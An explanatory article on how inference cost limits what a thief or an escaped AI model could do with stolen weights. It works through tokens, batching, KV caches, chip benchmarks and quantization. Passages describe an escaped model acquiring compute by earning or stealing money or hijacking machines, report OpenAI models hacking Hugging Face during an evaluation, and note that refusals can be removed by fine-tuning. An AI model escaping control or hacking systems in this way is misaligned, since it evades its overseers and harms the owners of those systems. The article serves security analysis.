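# Inference cost in threat models of stolen and escaped AI models

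## Why does the cost of running a model matter once its weights are gone?

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained AI model. It matters to AI security because a model's most valuable part, its weights, is a set of files that a thief can copy without getting the data center that ran them. What the copy can then do depends partly on how capable the model is, and partly on how many chips its new holder can find and how much work each chip does in an hour.

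### Weights, inference and tokens

A model's files hold its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by many connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software.

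Running a trained model to produce an output from an input is called inference. When a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip, specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), turn the request into numbers and use the model's weights to compute a reply. Unlike a reference book, which costs nothing to consult again, a model needs a new computation, and the power to run it, for every request.

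The unit of that work is the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". A language model writes by predicting one likely token after another, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Companies often charge by the token for this reason. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. That reasoning takes computation too, so the token count includes more than the answer a user sees.

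### What a thief avoids and what a thief still pays

Training is a one-off expense for each model, and a thief who takes the finished weights pays none of it. Bengio and colleagues say the main stage, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the result for particular uses. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND, gives older estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those sums leave out much of what a developer spends on talent and infrastructure, which the thief also avoids.

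The cost of running a stolen model starts when the thief switches it on and grows with every hour and every additional session. Most stolen software has no comparable cost. A pirated spreadsheet program runs on each user's own laptop, however many people copy it. But a leading AI model needs expensive chips with a lot of fast memory, which someone has to buy, rent or hijack.

Besides the weights and chips, a thief needs the model's architecture, meaning the plan of how the weights fit together, and code that carries out the computation. RAND (2024) names the architecture and the compute for inference as the only two remaining prerequisites, and judges the architecture harder to secure than the weights. It is uncertain how much lacking the architecture would hinder a thief. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one contributor imagined a thief who has only a long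 list of named arrays of numbers, and guessed that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. The same contributor thought the case unrealistic, since a thief who reached the weights could probably take important parts of the code as well. "Stealing the weights" is therefore usually shorthand for stealing the weights and whatever else is necessary to run them. This shorthand is reasonable as long as it excludes the chips, which can't be copied as code can.

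The theft also removes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Nevo points out that monitoring has no effect on a copy running elsewhere, and that a thief can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples. Without monitoring or refusals, the thief's supply of compute is one of the few limits left on how heavily they can use the model.

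### A stolen model has an owner, an escaped model does not

A stolen model is one whose weights an outside person, group or state has taken and runs for its own ends. The budget for running it is whatever the new owner is willing to spend, which may be anything from a criminal's savings to a government's data centers. The owner also has the ordinary means of getting hardware, such as a bank account, a company and perhaps a building with a power supply.

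An escaped model runs outside its developer's control, with no human directing it or paying its bills, so it must find its own compute. It could earn or steal money and rent chips, or break into other people's machines and use them until the owners notice. Each route has obstacles that would barely hinder a human thief. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Some of their evidence on self-replication concerns Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the finding is better read as an example of an obstacle than as a measure of what models can do now.

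The term "escaped model" is narrower than it may sound. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. An escaped model on one rented server, which the cloud company could quickly switch off, would not meet that description. A model can also misbehave without escaping. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked into the AI repository Hugging Face. They did so during OpenAI's own evaluation, where a model does not have to find a way to pay for its chips.

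Theft and escape can overlap. A person might shelter an escaped model and pay for its servers, and a stolen model might cover part of its running costs through fraud. The scale of the threat depends on how much compute is available each hour and whether someone can cut it off.

### How much work a budget buys

People commonly speak of "copies" of a model, but the word is slippery. One set of weights loaded onto one group of chips can serve many sessions at the same time, so counting copies of the files says little about how much is going on. A better unit is the concurrent agent: one continuously running session of a model working on a task. ("Agent" here has its usual meaning in AI, a model equipped with tools such as a web browser or a command line so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.) Two short equations connect agents to money:

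total work done = concurrent agents × speed × time

concurrent agents = budget per hour ÷ cost per agent-hour

The cost per agent-hour is the hourly price of a chip divided by the number of agents it can run at once at a stated speed. If a model is too large for one chip, the cost is the hourly price of the group of chips that holds it, divided by the number of agents the group can run at once at that speed. For an escaped model, or a thief using hijacked machines, "budget per hour" means the market rental price of the compute they control.

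Putting the second equation into the first gives a more compact form:

total work done = total money spent × (speed ÷ cost per agent-hour)

If speed is measured in tokens per hour, the fraction on the right is the number of tokens per dollar, which is the inverse of the price per token. Anyone who knows the speed can therefore convert between the price per token and the price per agent-hour.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a thief can spend $1,000 an hour for 100 hours, or $100,000 in total, and each agent finishes two tasks an hour.

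| Cost per agent-hour (invented) | Concurrent agents | Tasks finished in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| $1 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| $10 | 100 | 20,000 |

Every row assumes the same model and the same budget, so a tenfold increase in running cost cuts the number of agents, and the work they do, to a tenth. A thief with the running cost in the bottom row could still finish 200,000 tasks by continuing for 1,000 hours instead of 100, but it would cost $1 million and take about six weeks instead of four days. Running for longer can make up for a low hourly budget, but it doesn't reduce the cost of each task, and it gives defenders more time to notice.

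The thief needs finished tasks, so the speed term also depends on how many tokens each task takes, which can vary widely. If a model needs ten times as many tokens to reach an answer, each agent finishes a tenth as many tasks an hour, which reduces the total as much as a tenfold rise in price would.

The equations also treat agents and speed as interchangeable, since doubling either one doubles the product. This is about right for work that splits into separate pieces, such as sending a million fraudulent messages, but not for work where each step depends on the result of the one before. A hundred slow agents cannot finish a long chain of reasoning a hundred times faster than one. Agents working together also duplicate effort and spend tokens on coordination, so the product is closer to an upper limit on useful work than to a forecast of it.

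### Why more copies do not make up for a weaker model

The equations don't include how capable each copy of the model is, and running more agents only sometimes makes up for lower capability.

Running many copies of a model helps most when a task can be attempted repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and three hundred give 95%. For a thief trying to break into a computer system, enough attempts can make even a poor hacker dangerous. But this depends on two conditions. First, somebody has to be able to recognize the success among the failures, which is easy for a break-in and hard for, say, an untested recipe. Second, the attempts have to be independent. Sessions of one model share the same weights and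 tend to share the same blind spots, so if the model lacks some necessary piece of knowledge, *p* is zero no matter how many agents try.

The cost of running a stolen model affects how much a thief can do with a given level of ability, but the number of agents the thief can run doesn't show whether that ability is dangerous. A single session of a sufficiently capable model, costing a few dollars, may supply the one thing an attacker was missing.

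### Are stolen weights nearly everything, or nearly nothing?

Two opposite intuitions are common in writing about weight theft. One is that having the weights is as good as having the whole system. Nevo put the price of inference at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens and called the compute "negligible" compared with the cost of producing the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a more recent paper that proposes a way to obscure how weights are arranged in a chip's memory, says a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". On this view, the loss is more or less complete once the weights are out, and almost all security spending should go toward keeping them in.

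The other intuition is that weights are worth little without a data center. A thief with a handful of chips can run the model only on a small scale, while the developer goes on running the same model, or a better one, on a far larger scale. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the most careful version of this argument, which is also milder. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that theft loses some of its appeal if running costs come to dominate, though not for a thief who needs only a few tasks done well.

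People disagree partly because they picture different amounts of use, as Nevo's own figures show. At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a thousand long answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a thief $10, which is negligible. An agent that works around the clock and produces 50 tokens a second would generate 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of 90 cents. This speed is invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of the text the agent reads. Running ten thousand such agents for a year would cost about $79 million, roughly the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

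The same price per token can therefore be trivial or ruinous, depending on how many tokens the thief wants. The price also depends on how the model is run, not just on its weights. Half a cent per 1,000 tokens presumably reflects a competent operator keeping the chips busy with many sessions at once. A thief running one session on the same machine would still pay for the whole machine, so each token would cost more.

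## What decides how many copies a machine can run, and how fast?

Renting a chip costs the same whether it serves one session or fifty, so the cost per agent-hour depends on how many sessions an operator can fit onto each chip. That number depends on how fast the chip calculates, how fast it reads its memory, how much memory it has and, when a model is too big for one chip, how fast the chips can pass data to each other. Which of these is the tightest limit depends on whether the model is processing input or generating output.

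### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first reads the prompt, which includes the user's request and any files, web pages or earlier conversation that come with it. This stage is called prefill. All of the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It fetches the weights from memory one block at a time and applies each block to every token in the prompt. Because each fetch is used for so many tokens, the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic, so a chip that does more operations per second reads the prompt faster.

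Writing the answer, or decode, is different because the model must generate each token before starting the next. The chip has to read the weights again for every token, and for a single session it does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, so memory can't deliver weights fast enough to keep it busy. The H200, an NVIDIA data center chip, can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only about 4.8 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes up one byte, a single session uses about half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

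The speed at which a chip reads its memory, called memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling on how fast one session can write:

speed ceiling of one session = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model that reads 100 gigabytes (GB) of weights for each token could generate at most 48 tokens a second on one H200. Storing each weight in fewer bits raises this limit because fewer bytes have to be read. Speculative decoding can also raise it. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens for one reading of its weights.

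### The KV cache

To write each new token, the model has to refer back to the text before it. Recomputing all of that text every time would be very slow, so the model stores some intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values. This store is the KV cache. It grows with every token the model reads or writes, and each session needs its own. For full speed it has to sit in the same fast memory as the weights, so the weights and the sessions compete for space:

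largest number of sessions = memory left after the weights ÷ KV cache per session

Agents need a lot of this space. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded coding agents at work for *AA-AgentPerf*, a test of AI hardware. The model receives about 27,000 tokens on average each time the agent calls it, and the median reply is only about 150 tokens. Sessions can grow beyond 100,000 tokens. An agent that opens a file, runs a command and looks at the result sends nearly the same text each time, with a little more added at the end.

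The cache saves the model from reading the old text again. In *AgentX*, a second benchmark built on coding agents, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95% of the input was already in the cache. An operator who runs short of memory loses some of this saving. They can run fewer sessions, delete caches and recompute them later, or move caches to the server's slower ordinary memory. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that when caches were moved this way on H200 chips, the delays became unreasonable as the number of users grew.

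### Batching and mixture of experts

A single session leaves the chip's arithmetic units almost idle, so the operator can use batching, which processes many sessions together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. In the example above, one session writes 48 tokens a second. Ten sessions in a batch would each still write at close to 48, so the chip would produce almost 480 tokens a second for the same rent. On an H200 with 8-bit weights, about 200 sessions could share each reading before arithmetic became the limit. Tom's Hardware likewise notes, in discussing benchmark results, that a chip reaches its highest throughput (total tokens per second) when it serves many clients at once.

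In practice, the KV cache usually stops the savings earlier. Sessions can share the weights, but each one has to read its own cache. A fuller version of the speed formula includes both:

speed per session ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ (weights read + number of sessions × KV cache read per session)

When a machine runs few sessions, most of the data it reads from memory is model weights, and an extra session barely slows the others. As more sessions are added, their caches come to make up most of the reading. Each extra session then slows the others enough that total output hardly grows.

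Many of the largest models use a design called a mixture of experts, which changes this calculation. Much of the model consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore does far less arithmetic per token than a model of the same size without experts. But all the experts have to stay in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

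Different sessions also pick different experts, so the sessions in a small batch share little of the weight reading. The table is for a model with 0.8 terabytes (TB) of weights that uses 1/32 of them for each token, running on eight H200s with a combined bandwidth of 38.4 TB a second. The 1/32 share and the random choice of experts are assumptions for illustration. The table leaves out the KV cache and the time chips spend communicating.

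| Sessions in the batch | Share of weights read at each step | Ceiling per session (tokens a second) | Ceiling for the whole server (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 27% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 96% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 48 | 48,000 |

No real server would reach the speed in the first row, because delays between chips would slow it down. The last two rows show that going from 100 sessions to 1,000 barely slows each session, since the server is already reading nearly all the weights at every step. But the server needs enough memory for 1,000 KV caches. Mixture of experts therefore favors operators who have both a lot of memory and enough work to fill it.

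### Splitting a model across linked chips

A model with 0.8 TB of weights doesn't fit on one chip. An H200 has 141 GB of fast memory, and the newer GB300 has 288 GB. The operator has to divide the model, either by cutting each layer into pieces so that several chips work on the same token, or by putting different experts on different chips. Both methods combine the chips' memory bandwidth, which raises the maximum speed, but they also require the chips to exchange results at many layers for every token. If the links between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

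A standard server has eight chips joined by fast links, but the links between servers are usually much slower. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips through one fast network. NVIDIA describes spreading the experts across the whole rack, so that each chip holds only a few and receives tokens from thousands of sessions. A large group of chips also lets the operator assign some to reading prompts and others to writing answers, which stops a long prompt from delaying other replies. Seventy-two chips scattered over nine buildings have as much memory and computing power as 72 chips in a rack, but they can't work together in this way.

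### Faster agents or more agents

The number of copies a machine can run depends on how fast each copy has to be. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modeled this tradeoff for the research group Epoch AI. Erdil's model accounts for limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth of links between chips, as well as latency, the fixed delay each time chips communicate. It searches through batch sizes and ways of dividing the language model among chips to find the fastest session at each cost per token. This produces a curve for each language model, from slow, cheap tokens to fast, expensive ones.

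Large batches make each session cheapest because many sessions share each read of the weights. The operator can make sessions faster by using smaller batches, but each session then costs more. They can also spread the model over more chips, which adds memory bandwidth but also communication delay. Eventually the extra delay cancels out the time saved on reading memory, and spending more can't make a session any faster on that hardware.

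Erdil's paper presents a theoretical model from June 2025. Chips and language models have changed since then, so the tradeoff it describes between cost and speed is more useful now than its specific prices. A thief who wants thousands of agents to work through a list of separate targets can run them slowly at a lower cost, but one who needs a single agent to finish a long chain of steps before anyone notices has to accept a higher cost for speed, and may have to leave most of the machine's capacity unused to get it.

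### DeepSeek V4 Pro on a server and on a rack

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful stand-in for a stolen model because it is open-weight, so anyone can measure how it runs. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up about 0.8 TB at 4 bits each.

The table compares an eight-chip H200 server with a 72-chip GB300 rack. The 2 GB cache per session is an invented figure. The last row assumes that each machine reads all the weights once per token, and that a GB300 reads 8 TB a second.

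| | Eight H200 chips | Rack of 72 GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total fast memory | 1.13 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory left after the weights | 0.33 TB | 19.9 TB |
| Memory left per chip | 41 GB | 277 GB |
| Largest number of sessions at 2 GB each | about 160 | about 10,000 |
| Share of bandwidth spent on weights at 30 tokens a second | 62% | 4% |

The rack has nine times as many chips as the server but about 60 times as much memory for sessions, because a single set of weights fills most of the server's memory and only about 4% of the rack's. The weights also take up a larger share of the server's memory bandwidth. At 30 tokens a second, reading them uses well over half of that bandwidth and leaves little for reading the sessions' caches.

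Measurements on two similar racks also suggest that memory matters a great deal. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 rack reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of the earlier GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both racks have the same number of chips, but each GB300 chip has 288 GB of memory, 50% more than the GB200's 192 GB. SemiAnalysis credits the extra memory, though the GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic faster, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

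### What AA-AgentPerf measured

Formulas like these give upper limits. To measure how many agents real machines can serve, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on several systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The recordings came from open-weight models fixing problems in public software projects. Each simulated agent works through up to 200 turns and pauses after each tool use, typically for about a second, to mimic the wait while a command runs.

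The benchmark measures the largest number of agents that a system can serve at a target speed. It doubles the number of agents until the system fails, then narrows the range to find the limit. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets were 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. To meet a target, a system must run at least three quarters of requests at that speed and start answering 95% of requests within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. Operators may use the methods that commercial services use, such as speculative decoding and cache reuse, and Artificial Analysis checks that these don't lower the quality of the answers.

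In NVIDIA's published comparison of its own chips on the benchmark, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each H200 ran 1.4, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt of power, the figures were 61,400 and 2,600, a ratio of 24. The ratio per megawatt is smaller because the newer chip uses more electricity. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts for a GB300 and 540 for an H200. For someone who rents chips by the hour, the relevant figures are the ratio per chip and the difference in rent.

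The speed these figures refer to is less clear. NVIDIA labels them all as results at 30 tokens a second and lists the benchmark's targets as 30, 100 and 300. But Artificial Analysis has no 30-token target for this model. In another post, NVIDIA uses targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second, which match those of Artificial Analysis, and claims an advantage of up to 20 times per megawatt.

The news site Forkast puts the GB300 rack at 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, which is 1.83 million tokens a second per megawatt. NVIDIA's 61,400 agents would give almost the same total, 1.84 million, at 30 tokens a second. The totals should be close if reading the caches takes up most of the bandwidth, because doubling the speed then halves the number of sessions. If the 61,400 figure belonged to the 60-token target, the rack would have produced twice as many tokens in total while serving each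 agent three times as fast, which is very unlikely. So the 57.5 agents per chip probably come from a run at 30 tokens a second, outside the published targets. At 20 tokens a second, the same rack would hold about 86 agents per chip, provided the chips drew the same power.

The ratio of 41 probably also overstates how much better the newer hardware is. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Tuning can make a large difference. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), doubleAI, which sells an optimization tool, reports running a smaller DeepSeek model on B200 chips at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same type of chip. A threefold gain on the H200 alone would reduce the ratio from 41 to about 14.

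Memory per chip explains only part of the difference. By the session formula, a GB300 in the rack has room for about seven times as many sessions as an H200 in the server. The rest of the difference must come from faster memory, faster arithmetic, the links across the rack and better tuning.

Artificial Analysis has since changed how it reports results. Under its current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the company plots each system's total throughput against the speed of each request, instead of counting agents at a few fixed speeds. It also divides throughput by the rental price of the chips, which is closer to what a thief would want to know. Total throughput now includes input tokens, even cached ones, so it can't be compared directly with the number of tokens that agents write.

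### Why operations per second mislead

Arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), a common measure for comparing AI chips, is a poor guide to how fast a chip can write answers, because the chip is often waiting for data from memory. It works better for tasks that keep the arithmetic units busy, such as training a model or reading long prompts. A GB300 does about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, yet it served 41 times as many agents in the figures above. Even if better tuning reduced that ratio to 14, FLOP/s would still understate the difference several times over.

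The H200 is a cleaner example. It uses the same processor as the earlier H100 but has more and faster memory, as the investment firm Wing notes in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Its FLOP/s rating is the same, but it delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A comparison of FLOP/s would miss this gain, which may come partly from having room for larger batches and partly from reading memory faster.

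In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of the world's inference capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold.

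The same correction applies to estimates of what a thief could do. Converting a thief's chips into FLOP/s tends to understate what a modern rack can do and overstate what a collection of older or poorly connected chips can do. Even a better index would describe only the hardware, not whether the thief has enough work to fill large batches or the skill to set up the software.

### One stolen file, very different numbers of agents

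The cost per agent-hour is a chip's hourly price divided by the number of agents it serves, so the gap between the two chips affects what a thief pays. Suppose, for illustration, that an H200 rents for $3 an hour and a GB300 for $6. An agent-hour then costs $2.14 on the H200, which serves 1.4 agents, and about 10 cents on the GB300, which serves 57.5. A thief with $1,000 an hour to spend could run about 470 agents on H200s or 9,600 on GB300s, using the same stolen file.

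But those prices assume that the machines are full. If the thief has only one agent to run, the rack costs $432 an hour, 18 times as much as the older eight-chip server at $24. At these rents, a thief who has to take the whole rack needs about 200 agents before it becomes the cheaper option. SemiAnalysis similarly found in its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the H200 was competitive with newer chips on performance per dollar when there were few simultaneous sessions, and fell behind only as the number of sessions grew.

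A small operator's results can fall far below the best ones. The research institute imec tested coding agents on rented and self-hosted chips for aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). One of the models was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that takes up 1.4 TB. A server with eight B200 chips has 1.5 TB of memory, which left no room for the KV cache, so the team moved to eight B300s with 2.3 TB. On that server, Kimi K3 served 16 sessions, or two per chip, and generated 122 tokens a second in total, less than 8 per session. The median task took 38 minutes, about eight times as long as with the commercial service the team used for comparison.

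The B300 has as much memory per chip as the GB300 in NVIDIA's rack, which served 57.5 agents per chip at 30 tokens a second. The comparison is uneven because Kimi K3 is a different and larger model. Still, the imec server had about 0.9 TB left after loading the weights, or 56 GB for each of its 16 sessions, so memory was probably not the main limit. The small batch, the eight-chip server and less specialized tuning are likelier explanations. A thief with one server would face the same difficulties, and might also have to write much of the serving software if the model had an unfamiliar design.

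A model that runs slowly can still do good work. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of the coding tasks in imec's test, compared with 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, although imec warns that Kimi K3 may have seen some of the tasks in training. A thief with a single server could run only a few slow agents, but each could be as capable as the developer's own.

Better hardware than the GB300 rack is also arriving. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agents' work, according to the company's own measurements. The number of agents a stolen model can support therefore depends on which chips the thief can get at the time, as well as how many.

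The choice of model matters as much as the choice of chip. Figures based on DeepSeek V4 Pro may overstate how many copies a thief could run of the models most worth stealing. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. Running nonstop, agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro would supply as many working hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Agents based on today's most capable models would supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million employees, so the same chips could run 11 to 57 times as many DeepSeek agents. At that ratio, if a GB300 can serve 57.5 DeepSeek agents, it could serve only about one to five agents based on a leading model.

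## What is the least hardware that can run a stolen frontier model?

The servers and racks compared so far keep every weight in fast memory next to the chips. A thief who has neither can store each weight in fewer bits, which can make the model less capable, or keep the weights in slower, cheaper memory, which makes the model slower. The thief can also do both.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

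A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value in one of the smaller sets. The typical size of a weight varies across a model, so the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. Multiplying the rounded values by their block's factor approximately recovers the original weights.

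Suppose a block contains the weights 0.021, −0.038, 0.033 and 0.070, and the 4-bit format holds whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program uses a scaling factor of 0.01, so that the largest weight becomes 7. It divides each weight by 0.01, rounds the results, and stores 2, −4, 3 and 7. Multiplying these by 0.01 gives 0.02, −0.04, 0.03 and 0.07, all within 0.003 of the original weights.

If the last weight were 0.70 instead, the scaling factor would have to rise to 0.1, and the other three weights would all round to zero. A few outlying values cause most of the error because each one makes the steps coarser for every other weight in its block.

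The simplest remedy is to use smaller blocks. DeepSeek V4 has one scaling factor for every 32 weights, so an outlier can spoil at most 31 others. If the factor takes 8 bits, it adds a quarter of a bit per weight. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) lists other methods. Some rescale the weights that matter most before rounding, and others "rotate" the weights, mixing them mathematically so that an outlier's size spreads over many values.

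These methods are already close to their limit. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) notes that after rotation, the best 2-bit codes come within about 10% of the lowest error theoretically possible. Its own gains come mainly from choosing which parts of the model get more bits and from tuning on text like what an agent writes.

### Ten H100s for the weights alone

The memory that the weights fill is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8 to give bytes. For a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, that gives:

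| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100 chips (80 GB) | H200 chips (141 GB) | B300 chips (268 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.2 TB | 40 | 23 | 12 |
| 8 | 1.6 TB | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.8 TB | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The memory sizes come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, which puts the B300 a little below the usual figure of 288 GB, but the chip counts are the same with either figure. These counts leave almost no room for the sessions' KV caches. Since the chips normally come in servers of eight, ten H100s in practice means two servers. The H100 also has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it must expand the weights to a wider format before calculating, which means that storing them in 4 bits saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

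The first two rows are hypothetical for V4 Pro itself. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that the company rounded the expert weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, which let the model adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek serves the model with the same 4-bit weights. Someone who stole a model like this would start with about 0.8 TB of weights and could save memory only by compressing them below 4 bits. For the same reason, 6block's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 GGUF*, a set of compressed versions for local use, includes nothing at 4 bits or above.

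Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their models' size or how many bits they use per weight, so a thief might be able to compress a stolen model a lot or hardly at all. At 4 bits, each additional trillion weights takes up 0.5 TB, the memory of a little over six H100s.

### How much quality the model loses

Models lose almost no performance in tests at 8 bits. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated customer-service agents on models with 9 to 35 billion weights, and no model's score fell significantly at 8 bits.

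At 4 bits the loss is usually small too, if the rounding method is good. The table shows Lian and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. The ranges cover the quantization methods they tried.

| Bits per weight | Average on six reasoning tests | Average on three general tests | Extra reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.8% | 73.0% | – |
| 4 | 74.1–77.3% | 71.7–73.3% | 4–43% |
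| 3 | 64.4–74.7% | 68.7–71.3% | 19–60% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, and some 4-bit versions scored above the original. The choice of method matters much more at 3 bits, where the best method lost almost nothing on reasoning and the worst lost ten points.

Quantization lowers accuracy more on long reasoning than on short questions, especially in small models. Quantizing the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B to 3 bits lowered its reasoning average from 72.5% to between 45.7% and 67.1%, while its general average fell by less than four points. Lian and colleagues suggest that small errors compound over many reasoning steps.

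Quantized models tend to write longer chains of reasoning, even when they reach the right answer. The last column of the table shows this effect, which accuracy scores don't measure. In one test, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, although the 4-bit software could generate each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. A thief who quantizes a model may therefore fit it on fewer chips without finishing tasks any sooner.

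### Agents at 4 bits and below

Compressing a model to 4 bits can cause errors that don't show up in an agent's final score. In Jang and colleagues' tests, no 4-bit model scored significantly worse than its 16-bit original. But in a simulated telecom support job, the share of tool calls in which Gemma-4-31B tried to use a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When the researchers recalculated it with only two allowed, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

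Qwen-3.6 rarely made this mistake at either 16 or 4 bits, so the damage depends on the model. It also depends on the job. An agent inside someone else's network, where a failed command can set off an alarm, probably can't get away with ten mistakes.

Other results at 4 bits are mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues, who found drops of 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow generation but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Retraining can recover most of the loss. *SteerDistill* (2026) describes training a quantized agent to follow the full model at the points where their behavior diverges. The retrained 4-bit agents scored within one point of the originals on average across five agent benchmarks. A thief could do the same, but would need chips and skill for training as well as for inference.

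Below 4 bits, a model can perform almost as well as the original on short tasks but much worse on long ones. In Kim's example, a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, against 97.7% for the 16-bit original. But it solved 63% as many tasks as the original on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. None of the earlier versions at 3 bits or fewer exceeded 72%.

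Kim's own versions did much better, solving 47 of the 113 tasks at 3 bits and 46 at 2.5 bits, about the same as the original's 44. At 2 bits they solved 33. Kim ran each task only once, and the results for the earlier versions come from another group that used different agent software, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a thief who picks a 3-bit version by its score on short tests could lose a third of the model's ability on long tasks without noticing.

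Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rounding to 2 bits damaged Qwen3-32B mildly and Qwen3-8B much more, with the smaller model more often getting stuck in loops or using up its token budget. If the trend continues, a model with over a trillion weights should do well at 2 bits, though 32 billion is a long way to extrapolate from.

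### Ordinary memory, gaming cards and workstations

Because V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, it reads only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, or about 25 GB at 4 bits. Ordinary server memory can supply that much data dozens of times a second, so a thief who wants to run only one session doesn't need ten H100s.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, built a machine from two server processors, 1.15 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The processors store the experts and run them while the model generates text. The gaming cards run the rest of the model and process the prompts. The machine generated 28 tokens a second with a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and 22.4 with an 8-bit version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion.

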